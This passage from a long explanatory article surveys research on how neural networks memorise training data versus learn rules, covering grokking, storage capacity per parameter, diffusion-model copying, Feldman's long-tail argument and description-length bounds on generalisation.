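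Compressing the file of parameters directly doesn't work, because the parameters are full of random digits left over from the starting values and from training, which keep the compressed size almost constant. DeMoss and colleagues therefore first simplified the network as far as they could without changing its training loss by more than a set amount. They rounded the parameters and replaced each layer's grid of weights with one that takes fewer numbers to describe. Then they compressed the result with bzip2, a standard program, which made the files 30 to 40 times smaller than direct compression did.

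The compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Without weight decay or any other penalty, it stayed high and the networks never generalised. The same rise and fall appeared for different limits on the change in loss. But in the main runs the researchers also penalised the complexity of the weight grids directly, so part of the fall may come from that penalty. The measure also has to be fairly precise to detect the fall. Rounding alone didn't reveal it for addition and subtraction in networks trained with ordinary weight decay.

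DeMoss and colleagues distinguish a network's capacity from its complexity. A parameter that can range up to λ with precision δ can hold log(λ/δ) bits, regardless of how much information it actually holds. The number and format of the parameters stayed the same throughout training, so only the network's compressed size reflected its shift from storing the answers to learning the rule. The compressed sizes are upper limits on complexity, and none was small enough to give a useful guarantee on test error.

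### Which settings produce grokking

Grokking isn't limited to tasks with exact rules, such as the arithmetic tables where it first appeared. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and other models that aren't neural networks, in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*. A delay is therefore evidence about the training process, and networks can learn rules without one. In Song and Ye's experiments, for instance, smaller transformers learned division without a delay.

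Work from 2026 has pinned down the settings more precisely. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight strengths of weight decay, on arithmetic modulo 97:

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised late | Average time to generalise, compared with decay of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 10 each | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 6.0 times |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 2.3 times |
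| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 1.5 times |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 21 times |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

The paper's theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the weight decay if the weights shrink by the same factor in every run. The delay roughly follows this prediction for weight decays between 0.1 and 1.0, though the quantity that should be constant still varies by about 30% after correcting for the shrinkage. Outside this range, the same network, with the same capacity and data, mostly or always failed to generalise in the time allowed.

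*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) explains the inverse relationship with an exactly solvable linear model. After the model has fitted its training set, it can still change in ways that affect only its answers to new cases. These changes don't affect the training loss, so only weight decay drives them, and it does so slowly. The delay in modular addition followed the predicted scaling. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove limits on the length of the delay for linear regression with weight decay. They conclude that grokking results from particular training conditions and can be removed by adjusting them.

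Weight decay is still not essential to the delay, which can persist without it in the model that *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses. In that model, regularisation determines whether a given level of test performance can be reached at all. But a rule learned without weight decay may not last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that generalised and then, after about ten million steps without weight decay, lost the ability. Unlike the networks that Varma and colleagues retrained on less data, these kept the same training set throughout.

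## Does running out of storage make a network learn rules?

Morris and colleagues suggest that once a network can no longer store each example separately, it has to use the same parameters for what many examples have in common, which helps it generalise to new cases. If this is the main reason networks generalise, a network that has run out of room should learn rules and one with plenty of room should not. Experiments have found clear exceptions to both predictions, although a shortage of room does affect how fast a network memorises.

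### Filling networks with text and random tokens

Morris and colleagues also tested real language. They cut text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, into passages of 64 tokens and removed the 1% to 2% that cutting had made identical to others. They then trained networks of various sizes on larger and larger sets of passages, as they had done with random tokens.

At first, test loss rose as the training set grew. It began to fall only when the size of the training set in bits exceeded the network's capacity, at around 100,000 passages, depending on the number of parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, for example, a network with ten million parameters can hold 36 million bits, and 100,000 passages would fill it if each took 360 bits to encode. Memorisation, measured against the model that predicted the text best, rose as the data filled the network and then fell.

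They also tested whether the networks could recite their training text. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage, networks with very small training sets always produced the rest correctly. The success rate fell as the training set grew, but levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for 10,000 passages the networks had never seen. It stayed above zero because some passages are easy to continue, even for a network that hasn't seen them.

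A full network can still store some examples. Morris and colleagues also tried to tell whether a passage was in the training set from the network's loss on it. In some cases this scored 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5, even though the network could not recite any passage. Networks memorized passages with rare words most strongly. One network with 20 million parameters, trained on more English text than it could hold, recited a whole Japanese passage from a single token.

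Measured memorisation also falls partly because of the method, which counts zero for any passage that the reference model predicts better than the network does. As the network spreads its limited capacity over more passages, more of them count as zero, even if the network still holds a few details about each.

The random tokens are a better test of whether a full network has to learn rules. A network trained on more random sequences than it can hold is full, but it can't have learned a rule for them because there is none. Its test loss can't average less than 11 bits per token, the loss from giving every possible token the same probability. Yet Morris and colleagues saw test loss peak and fall here too, again where the size of the data began to exceed the network's capacity. The fall must have come from the network's wrong predictions becoming less confident, as in Cheng and Spiegel's networks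 with random labels.

The peak on real text is therefore weak evidence that the networks began to learn rules at that point. They did eventually learn general patterns of English, but each added passage gave them more examples of those patterns, which would help a network whether or not it had run out of storage.

Morris and colleagues wrote in their 2025 abstract that "grokking" begins when a network's capacity fills up. But grokking is a late change within one training run, and they compared networks trained on different amounts of data. Their result is closer to double descent, and their appendix cites the *Deep Double Descent* paper for the term "grokking". The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *How much can language models memorize?*, omits the term and says only that memorisation decreases as models begin to generalise.

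### Learning division with room to spare

Song and Ye tested the other prediction, that a network with plenty of room should not learn the rule. At the 0.785 bits per parameter they measured, a network needs about 55,200 parameters to store the training answers for the prime 113. The first networks to do well on both halves of the table were slightly smaller than this, as we might expect if networks learn the rule because they lack room to store the answers. But much larger networks also learned to divide without fitting the training half first.

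For the prime 107, the list takes about 38,400 bits and fits into 48,900 parameters. A network with 136,800 parameters had room for at least 107,000 bits, 2.8 times the size of the list. In at least one of ten runs, its accuracy on the unseen half still reached 98% by the time its accuracy on the training half reached 99%. Song and Ye call this immediate generalisation.

For the prime 197, Song and Ye trained networks of 18 sizes, from 107,000 to 10.1 million parameters, ten times each. The list takes about 147,000 bits, so the largest network had room for more than fifty copies of it. Of the 180 runs, 146 generalised as soon as they fitted the training half, 31 did so one to six epochs later, and three did neither in the time allowed.

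Some of the immediate runs may have had short delays that the measurements missed. Song and Ye measured training accuracy during each epoch with dropout on, which lowers accuracy, and measured accuracy on the unseen half afterwards with dropout off. When they measured training accuracy on random labels with dropout off, the networks reached 99% two to fourteen times sooner. But even if there was a short delay, a network with room for fifty lists never ran out of space, so running out can't be why it learned the rule.

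### Memorisation time and generalisation time

Song and Ye propose that the outcome depends on how long each solution takes to learn. They define the generalisation time as the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen half of the table. The memorisation time is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels that contain as many bits as the list.

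Let *P* be the number of parameters, *p* the prime and *f* the share of the network's capacity that the list would fill. These formulas fit their measurements reasonably well:

memorisation time ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5*f*)

generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × *p*^(−0.452) × *P*^(−1.11).

Doubling the number of parameters cuts the generalisation time by slightly more than half. It also halves *f*, and because *f* is in an exponent, the memorisation time can fall much more steeply. For the prime 113, the formulas give:

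| Parameters | Share of capacity the list would fill | Memorisation time (epochs) | Generalisation time (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 55% | 15,000 | 270 |
| 150,000 | 37% | 880 | 170 |
| 200,000 | 28% | 210 | 120 |
| 250,000 | 22% | 90 | 97 |

A network with 100,000 parameters has almost twice the capacity it needs to memorise the list, but memorising it would take about 55 times as long as learning the rule. At around 250,000 parameters the two take equally long, and in larger networks memorising is faster.

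This explains the three behaviours Song and Ye saw as they made the networks larger. The smallest networks did poorly on both halves of the table. Somewhat larger ones generalised immediately, because they learned the rule before they could have stored the list. Still larger ones grokked. Capacity affects the outcome mainly because memorisation becomes very slow long before a network is full.

Memorization may be even slower than the formula predicts, because Song and Ye's averages exclude runs that didn't finish within 5,000 epochs. For a network in which the list would fill 49% of the capacity, the formula gives about 5,500 epochs. When Song and Ye let two such runs continue, the networks took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs to fit the random labels.

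To test their explanation, Song and Ye compared two network sizes for each of ten primes from 97 to 139. One was the size at which the measured memorisation and generalisation times crossed. The other was the onset of grokking, the smallest size at which all ten runs generalised with a delay. Ranking the primes by either size gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.988 (1 would be identical order). The onset was typically about 32% below the crossing point. Adding the crossing point to a prediction based only on the size at which the list fits made it much more accurate.

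The correlation is impressive, but the two sizes were likely to be related because Song and Ye took both the generalisation time and the delay from the same record of accuracy on the unseen half. The delays near the onset were also tiny. For the prime 113, networks with about 138,000 parameters counted as grokking in every run, but the shortest delay was two epochs. By contrast, the networks in the previous section took thousands of epochs to generalise after fitting their training sets.

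The explanation was less well supported when Song and Ye changed the training settings. With different strengths of weight decay, they could find both sizes in only 19 of 42 cases, and the gap between them varied. The tests with different starting weights and numbers of layers were inconclusive. For addition and multiplication, the crossing point and the onset still rose together across five primes, but the onset was about 60% below the crossing point. Song and Ye therefore say that their method must be recalibrated for each task and setting. They add that a network may do some memorising while it learns the rule, which would affect the measured generalisation time.

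Their formulas did make one prediction that they could check on new data. Larger primes have larger tables, which take longer to memorise. For primes above about 168, the formulas predict that the two times never cross, so no network size should produce grokking in every run. Song and Ye still found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. For 197, consistent delays returned when they trained the networks on 40% of the table or less. This fits their explanation, because fewer examples take less time to memorise.

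### The same two times in image generators

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured similar times in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. During training, the network receives real images with added noise and has to predict the noise. A network that reached the lowest possible training loss could generate only copies of its training images.

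They trained networks with 1 million to 16 million parameters on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and compared them with real faces the network had not seen. They counted an image as a copy if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training photograph as from the second nearest.

A network with four million parameters produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs it trained on. It began to copy them after about 300 steps per photograph, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and three million for 10,000. After the faces became good and before copying began, it generated new faces. With fewer than about 330 photographs, copying would begin before the faces looked good.

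Bonnaire and colleagues used every photograph in every training step, so that all networks had seen each one equally often after the same number of steps. Copying still began later with more photographs, so a larger training set doesn't delay copying simply because the network sees each photograph less often.

These networks generalised first and memorised later, the reverse of grokking. They were producing new faces long before they memorised. Because they eventually memorised, they must have had enough room to do so, and running out of room can't have made them generalise. Stopping training in time kept a network that generalised, even though it could have stored many of its training photographs.

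Bonnaire and colleagues explain the two times with a random-features model. Training quickly reduces the parts of the model's error that reflect the source of the data. It takes longer to reduce the parts that depend on the particular training examples, and this time grows with the number of examples.

Above a certain number of training images, a network can't memorise them however long it trains. This limit depends on the network and the data. With 32,768 photographs, for instance, the loss on unseen faces was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps. Limited capacity can therefore prevent memorisation, but a network can generalise without reaching the limit.

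Network size had a different effect here than in the division experiments. Doubling the width of the layers roughly halved both the time the network took to learn the general pattern and the time it took to start memorising, so it did not change which came first. But Bonnaire and colleagues tried only three widths, and trained most of their networks with a simpler method than diffusion models usually use. The experiments show that a network can learn a general pattern before it memorises, but not that it has learned a rule, because there is no single correct new face.

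### Small and large networks on tasks with a rule

If limited storage makes networks more likely to learn rules, small networks should learn them more readily than large ones. Barron and White (2025) report this result in *Too Big to Think*. They trained character-level language models on every addition and subtraction of two numbers from 0 to 9 except 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5, then gave each network ten attempts at each of the four missing problems. They also trained networks on 50 capital cities, which follow no rule, and on both tasks together. The parameter counts below are for the networks trained only on arithmetic.

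| Parameters | Missing problems, arithmetic only | Capital cities, facts only | Missing problems, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| 10.63 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |

Barron and White conclude that the smallest network had to find the structure of arithmetic because it couldn't store the answers, while the larger ones could. The pattern held when they gave all the networks the same weight decay and no dropout. Training the largest network for 1.5 million steps instead of 30,000 did not help.

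However, the smallest network may have had room for the answers too. Sums of two digits have 19 possible results, and so do differences. The 196 training problems therefore take at most

196 × log₂(19) ≈ 830 bits,

or 0.57 bits per parameter. That is less than the lowest of the capacity estimates above, although those come from other networks and training procedures. It is far from certain, then, that this network was too small for a list.

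Four missing problems are also a very small test. Barron and White checked each network every 250 steps and reported its best overall score, which included those four problems. This favours any network that answers them correctly even briefly, though the smallest network answered them correctly several times. When they gave the smallest network numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions right and 4.75% of the subtractions. Barron and White accept that it had not learned a general procedure for arithmetic.

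The joint training is evidence against the idea that a full network learns rules. When the second-smallest network trained on each task separately, it learned all the capitals and all the training arithmetic. When it trained on both together, it got only 87.6% of the capitals right, and its score on addition fell from 98% to 95%. It had apparently run out of room, and this time learning a rule would have saved space, but it still solved none of the addition problems left out of its training data.

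Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that larger networks were better at learning rules. They used the design of OLMo, an open model family, to train language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added examples of two artificial tasks to the text at controlled frequencies. One task was to compare two items in a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. Each task used 100 arbitrary tokens as symbols and had 10,000 possible problems, half of which the researchers kept for testing.

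The larger networks learned rarer tasks and also did well on the 5,000 problems they had not seen. Only larger networks that saw modular addition often enough showed grokking on it. Huang and colleagues found that larger networks contained more of the wave patterns behind the rotation algorithm described earlier.

They explain this as competition between tasks. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features that reduce the total loss most. A feature's value is its importance to a task multiplied by how often the task occurs. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the examples and another 5%, and the importance of each task's features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have values of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's first feature has a value of 0.05. A network with room for four features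 therefore uses all four for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, although it could easily learn the rare task if that were its only task.

The small networks also forgot what they had learned about a rare task before they saw it again. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding either one example to every batch of training text or 100 examples to every hundredth batch. The total was the same, but the loss on the task was higher with longer gaps. In a network with 20 million parameters, the changes from ordinary text often overlapped with those that mattered for the comparison task, while in a network with a billion parameters there was almost no overlap on average. Retaining earlier examples for longer may therefore help a network find the rule behind them.

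The two studies differ in what the networks had to learn as well as in size. Barron and White's networks mostly had a single tiny table to learn. With only 196 problems to store, a list may need smaller weights than a rule. If so, the theory of Varma and colleagues would predict that a network keeps the list, which could explain why the larger networks never improved. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the rule had to compete with a huge amount of other text. Their results are stronger evidence about rule learning because they used thousands of unseen problems and varied both network size and task frequency. However, they tested only two artificial tasks, and they say their explanation does not fully account for why larger models learn more.

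All of the networks were probably full by the end of the longest runs. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest could store about 14 billion bits, while the 210 billion tokens in those runs contain 210 billion bits even at one bit per token. The smallest could store about 14 million bits, so the data exceeded its capacity by far the most. If running out of room were enough to make a network learn rules, the smallest should have learned modular addition most easily, but the larger networks did better.

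## Can a network store exceptions and learn the rule at once?

English speakers can form "jumped" by a rule, but they have to remember "went". As Farné and colleagues recount, linguists and cognitive scientists have long disagreed about whether people need separate mechanisms for the rule and the exceptions or whether one system can handle both.

A single neural network can store exceptions and learn the rule at once. Doshi and colleagues' networks reproduced wrong sums from their training set and still added unseen numbers correctly. It is less clear whether storing exceptions helps the network, and whether it takes up capacity the network needs to learn the rule.

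### When accuracy depends on single examples

Research on benign overfitting shows that fitting noise can be nearly harmless. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner sometimes has to store individual examples to reach the best possible accuracy.

Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species in many poses and settings. Some of these subtypes are common, but many others are rare, often appearing only once in a training set. Storing the label of that one example helps if the subtype is likely to come up again, but is almost useless if the subtype is extremely rare. One example isn't enough to determine which is the case.

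Suppose a learner has to sort photographs into two classes and gets 1,000 photographs for training. Half of all photographs come from uncommon subtypes and half from very rare ones. A coin toss decides the class of each subtype, so the learner can't infer it from the classes of other subtypes.

| | Uncommon subtypes | Very rare subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subtypes | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
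| Expected number that appear exactly once in training | 184 | 500 |
| Share of new photographs from those subtypes | 18.4% | 0.05% |

A learner that stores everything still has to guess on subtypes it has never seen, so it gets 34.2% of new photographs wrong, and no learner can do better. A learner that also guesses on the 684 subtypes it saw only once gets 43.4% wrong. Nearly all of this difference comes from the 184 uncommon subtypes among them, but the learner can't tell which ones they are, so it has to store about 500 almost useless labels too.

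Feldman's theorem makes this general. On average,

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (number of single examples that the learner gets wrong),

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subtype that appeared once in training. Here τ₁ is about 0.00027. Guessing gets half of the 684 wrong, which adds 342 × 0.00027, or 9.2 percentage points.

Feldman also worked out a more realistic case with 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples. The second most common subtype is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples have a subtype that no other example shares. With ten classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that guesses on those examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

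The argument applies only if the learner can't work out the labels without storing them. On the division table, it could compute the labels, so storing them wouldn't help. Some subtypes must also be common enough to appear again, and storing a photograph must change how the learner labels similar photographs.

Under these conditions, storing a wrong label can even be worthwhile. If a subtype has only one example, its label is usually the best guess available, even if some labels are wrong. If there are many other examples of the subtype, the learner can detect the mistake from their labels and does better to ignore it.

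### Removing memorised photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They score how strongly a training procedure memorises an example:

memorisation = P(network gives the example's label, if trained with it) − P(network gives the example's label, if trained without it).

If networks trained with a photograph give its label 95% of the time and networks trained without it do so 20% of the time, the photograph's score is 0.75. Like the definition in bits, this score excludes what the network could have learned from the other examples.

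Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training set, and compared the networks trained on a given example with those trained without it. This avoided the millions of training runs needed to leave out one example at a time.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training photographs had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. The high-scoring photographs were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled images. Removing that 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random, so the memorised photographs were only slightly more useful than average.

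A more specific prediction is that memorising a photograph should help a network classify new ones that resemble it. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training photograph raised accuracy on a test photograph of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test photographs, and 774 of those were paired with only one training photograph.

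Removing the training photographs in these pairs, about 2% of the training set at most, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test photographs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

This is good evidence that storing single examples can improve accuracy on new ones, but the measured loss of accuracy is probably exaggerated, because Feldman and Zhang chose the photographs for their effect on the same test set they used to measure it. The strongest pairs were also mostly near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of those looked alike without coming from the same set of photographs. MNIST, where the digits vary little and each has thousands of examples, had only 35 pairs.

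Feldman and Zhang also tested where in the network memorisation happens. They took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on random subsets. Only 38 photographs had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The frozen layers had already learned to represent unusual photographs much like others of their class. Most of the memorisation was therefore in the layers that also pick out general patterns, rather than in the last layer.

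*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended such tests to language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of their features.

### Storing details that don't matter

Feldman's argument is about labels, which take up little space. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proved that in some tasks, an accurate learner must also store a lot of information about the inputs, most of it irrelevant.

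In one of these tasks, the learner has to predict the next bit of a string. There are *n* training examples and *n* sources, each with its own hidden string of *d* random bits. Each example contains the name of a randomly chosen source, the beginning of its string up to a random point, and the next bit as the label. Random errors flip some of the bits. The learner is then tested on a new beginning from a random source.

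About 37% of the sources supply exactly one training example. A test question could be about any bit in that example, so the learner has to store every bit. It can't leave out the errors, because it has no second copy to compare with the first.

Brown and colleagues measure the irrelevant information as

I(*X*; *M* | *P*) = H(*X* | *P*) − H(*X* | *P*, *M*),

where *X* is the training set, *M* the trained model and *P* a complete description of where the data come from, including the hidden strings. This is close to Morris and colleagues' definition of memorisation, with perfect knowledge of the pattern as the reference. In this task, what remains to be counted is mostly the errors.

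By the theorem, for any *n* and *d*, there are tasks in which every learner whose error is within a small constant of the lowest possible must keep an amount of such information proportional to *n* × *d*. In the string task, with 1,000 examples, strings of 1,000 bits and a 10% chance of flipping each bit, a learner with the best possible accuracy must keep at least 76,000 bits. The bound falls to about 63,000 bits for a learner 0.1 percentage points less accurate, and it guarantees little or nothing for one a full point less accurate.

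The result holds for every learning algorithm and every type of model, but it makes strong assumptions about the task:

- The sources are independent, so examples from one reveal nothing about another.
- Many sources supply only one example. With enough data, every source would supply several, and the guarantee would weaken. In some other tasks, the learner could then also manage with a much smaller model, but here it would still need the hidden strings.
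- The learner comes close to the best accuracy possible with that amount of data.
- The learner doesn't know the hidden strings in advance. If it did, it could write down the ideal predictor and ignore the training set.

Brown and colleagues call independence a significant simplification for language and images. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) finds that memorisation is necessary in other tasks where the learner has only one relevant example.

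The theorem doesn't show that anyone could recover the stored information from the model. But on another artificial task, Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers and recovered an average of over 97% of the bits of the single examples, using only the classifiers' outputs.

### A rule and facts in the same weights

In these tasks the learner mostly lacks a rule that would supply the missing answers, but Farné and colleagues' Rules-and-Facts model contains both a rule and exceptions. Each input is a list of *d* random numbers. A fixed set of weights, called the teacher, defines the rule. Each number is multiplied by its weight, and the sign of the sum is the correct label. A fraction 1 − ε of the training examples have the teacher's label, and the remaining fraction ε, called the facts, have labels chosen by coin toss. The training data doesn't mark which examples are facts.

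The learner has to keep both its generalisation error, on new inputs, and its memorisation error, on the facts, low.

A linear learner, like the teacher, has one weight for each of the *d* numbers. If its weights match the teacher's, it gets every new input right but half the facts wrong, because a coin toss agrees with the rule half the time. To fit more facts, it has to move its weights away from the teacher's, which also changes its answers to new inputs.

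Farné and colleagues calculated both errors for training data with 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per weight. With this much data, no method can get the generalisation error below 20.1%. The linear learner reached 20.8% with the best penalty on large weights, but no penalty strength made both errors reasonably low.

Limited capacity doesn't explain this. A linear learner trained with the hinge loss, which pushes each example to the correct side of the boundary by a margin, can fit every label up to a certain number of examples per weight. Cover found that this limit is 2 when all the labels are random, and the formula gives about 3.8 when 10% of the examples are facts. The learner could therefore store every fact in this case, but only by getting worse at the rule.

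### How extra capacity helps

Farné and colleagues also studied random-features models, in which only the second layer learns. As the first layer gets wider, the model gets better at keeping both errors low at once. When the layer is infinitely wide, the model is equivalent to kernel regression, which compares a new input with every training example and adds up their contributions, weighted by similarity.

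The kernel *K*(ρ) gives the similarity of two inputs with correlation ρ. Two random inputs with many coordinates have a correlation near 0, while any input has a correlation of 1 with itself. Only two properties of the kernel therefore matter in this model:

μ₁² = *K*′(0)

μ⋆² = *K*(1) − *K*(0) − *K*′(0).

The value of μ₁² measures how quickly similarity grows with correlation when the correlation is near 0. It controls how training examples affect predictions for new inputs, and so how the model learns the rule. The value of μ⋆² is the extra similarity that an input has only with itself. The model can use it to correct its answer to one training example while barely affecting its other answers. A linear learner has μ⋆² = 0, so it can't make these corrections.

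We can see how the two compete when training minimises squared error plus a penalty of strength λ on large weights. For new inputs, μ⋆² has the same effect as an additional penalty, so the model predicts like a linear one with a total penalty of λ + μ⋆². Farné and colleagues' result for the best λ amounts to

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1),

as long as this doesn't require a negative λ. With 10% facts, the bracket is 0.94. If μ⋆² is 0.94 times μ₁², the best λ is zero, and without a penalty the model reproduces every fact. It then learns the rule as well as any of these kernels can and stores all the facts too.

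For the kernel that corresponds to ReLU units, μ⋆² is only 0.36 times μ₁². The model then learns the rule best with a positive penalty λ, which makes it forget some facts. Without a penalty, it stores every fact but learns the rule slightly less well. If μ⋆² is too large, the model stores the facts easily but learns the rule less well even without a penalty. The best ratio of μ⋆² to μ₁² also depends on the data, and rises to 5.3 if half the labels are facts.

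With the hinge loss, the best settings for the two aims are nearly the same. With either loss, these models learn the rule slowly. Once the dataset is large, quadrupling it only halves their generalisation error, while the best possible method would cut the error to a quarter. (For the hinge loss, the halving is a conjecture based on numerical results.) Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can learn as fast as the best possible method and also store the facts.

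### Cats, dogs and automobiles

To test these ideas on photographs, Farné and colleagues took three classes from CIFAR-10. They labeled cats +1, dogs −1, and each automobile +1 or −1 by coin toss. Fixed kernels showed a similar trade-off, but two kernels with the same μ₁ and μ⋆ now performed differently, so those two numbers no longer fully determined a kernel's performance.

They then trained networks without weight decay on 6,144 photographs, including 1,228 of automobiles. After training, they froze everything except each network's last layer and refitted that layer with penalties of every strength.

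When the first part of the network was random and untrained, the last layer that was best at telling new cats from dogs gave the wrong label for a substantial share of the automobiles. A trained two-layer network did better on both tasks, though some trade-off remained. In a trained four-layer network, the last layer that was best on new cats and dogs still gave the right label for every automobile. Training evidently produced features that kept the two kinds of information from interfering with each other.

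This was an easier test than learning English verbs. All the exceptions were automobiles, so the networks could distinguish them from the cats and dogs by appearance, whereas nothing about "go" marks it as irregular. Each network also had ample capacity, with about 2.7 million parameters to store 1,228 bits of automobile labels. The two trained networks differed in more than their number of layers, and Farné and colleagues don't claim that depth alone explains the result.

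### Stored answers alongside the rule

A network may use the rule when it recalls an exception. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on reasoning tasks in which a few examples had wrong answers. After the models had memorised the wrong answers perfectly, their internal values still contained the correct answers. Changing the internal values involved in computing correct answers substantially disrupted recall of the wrong ones.

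Stored examples in a network are therefore not evidence that it lacks a rule. If a language model recites a phone number from its training text, we learn that it stored the number, but not whether it can add. Even when a network has stored answers that a rule would give, it may also have learned the rule. Nanda and colleagues' network held both for thousands of epochs.

Stored examples can also hide a rule that a network has learned. Liu and Lu trained networks on arithmetic with about 80% of the labels wrong, and found that the networks could still recover the correct rule internally. Fitting the wrong labels suppressed the rule, so judging the networks by their answers alone could greatly underestimate what they had learned.

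## If a trained network has a short description, has it learned a rule?

Storage capacity describes how much a network of a given size could hold after training. A particular trained network can also be measured by the fewest bits needed to write it down, which can differ greatly between networks with the same number of parameters. For example, DeMoss and colleagues trained networks that first stored answers and later replaced them with a rule, and the networks could be compressed to a smaller size after the change.

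A short description is good evidence that a network has learned a rule, because a theorem connects short descriptions to performance on new cases. But the description has to be far shorter than the list of training answers, and for language models such descriptions have been hard to find.

### The bits for the model and the bits for its mistakes

The minimum description length principle, which goes back to work by Jorma Rissanen in 1978, compares models by how many bits it takes to send a dataset with their help. As Freeborn writes it, the total for data *D* and a model *H* is

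L(*H*) + L(*D* | *H*),

where L(*H*) is the length of the model's own description and L(*D* | *H*) is the number of bits needed to write down the data once the receiver has the model. The best model is the one with the smallest total.

Suppose we want to send someone 50,000 yes-or-no labels for photographs that they already have. If about half the labels are yes, a plain list takes 50,000 bits. A program of 1,000 bits that gets 95% of the labels right does much better. We send the program and then the corrections, which take

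50,000 × (0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95)) ≈ 14,300 bits,

for a total of 15,300. Another program gets every label right but takes 20,000 bits. By this standard it is the worse model despite its perfect fit, because it spends more bits on the exceptions than a list of corrections would. A lookup table saves nothing at all, since it only moves the 50,000 bits from the data to the model.

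A network that outputs probabilities can take the place of the program. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, turns the probabilities into a code with the same lengths as in the capacity measurements, so a label given a probability of 95% takes 0.07 bits and one given 5% takes 4.3 bits. The receiver runs the same network to decode the labels. Better predictions give a shorter code, and the average code length is the usual training loss measured in bits.

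But the receiver also needs the network. Morris and colleagues left out the bits needed to send it because they were measuring how much information the parameters held, but those bits can be by far the larger part of the description. At 32 bits per parameter, the small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 takes about 53 million bits, while the labels it fitted take 166,000. The network would have to be compressed to about a three-hundredth of its size before sending it took fewer bits than sending the labels.

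A network's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute this in general, and compressing the network's file gives only an upper limit. A small compressed file proves that the network has a short description, but a large one may only mean that nobody has found the right way to compress it.

### What a short description guarantees

Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions are 1,000 bits long or shorter, but there are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign 50,000 yes-or-no labels. If the labels came from coin tosses, the chance that at least one of those descriptions reproduced them all would be below 1 in 2⁴⁸⁹⁹⁹. A short description that fits all the labels is therefore very unlikely to fit by luck.

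The countable-hypothesis bound, which Wilson uses to explain why large networks generalise, turns this into a guarantee. A hypothesis *h* is one particular function that training might produce. Before seeing the data, we give every hypothesis a weight P(*h*), called its prior, such that all the weights add up to at most 1. If the loss on any single example stays within a range of width Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

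expected loss on new examples ≤ average training loss + Δ × √( (ln(1/P(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2*n*) ),

where *n* is the number of training examples. When the loss just counts mistakes, Δ is 1. We can give a hypothesis with a description of *C* bits the weight 2^(−*C*), which makes ln(1/P(*h*)) about 0.693 × *C*. (These weights add up to at most 1 as long as no description is the beginning of another.)

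The proof is short:

1. Pick one hypothesis without looking at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that its expected loss exceeds its training loss by *t* or more is at most e^(−2*nt*²/Δ²).
2. Give each hypothesis its own margin *t*, chosen so that this chance equals P(*h*) × δ. Solving for *t* gives the second term of the bound.
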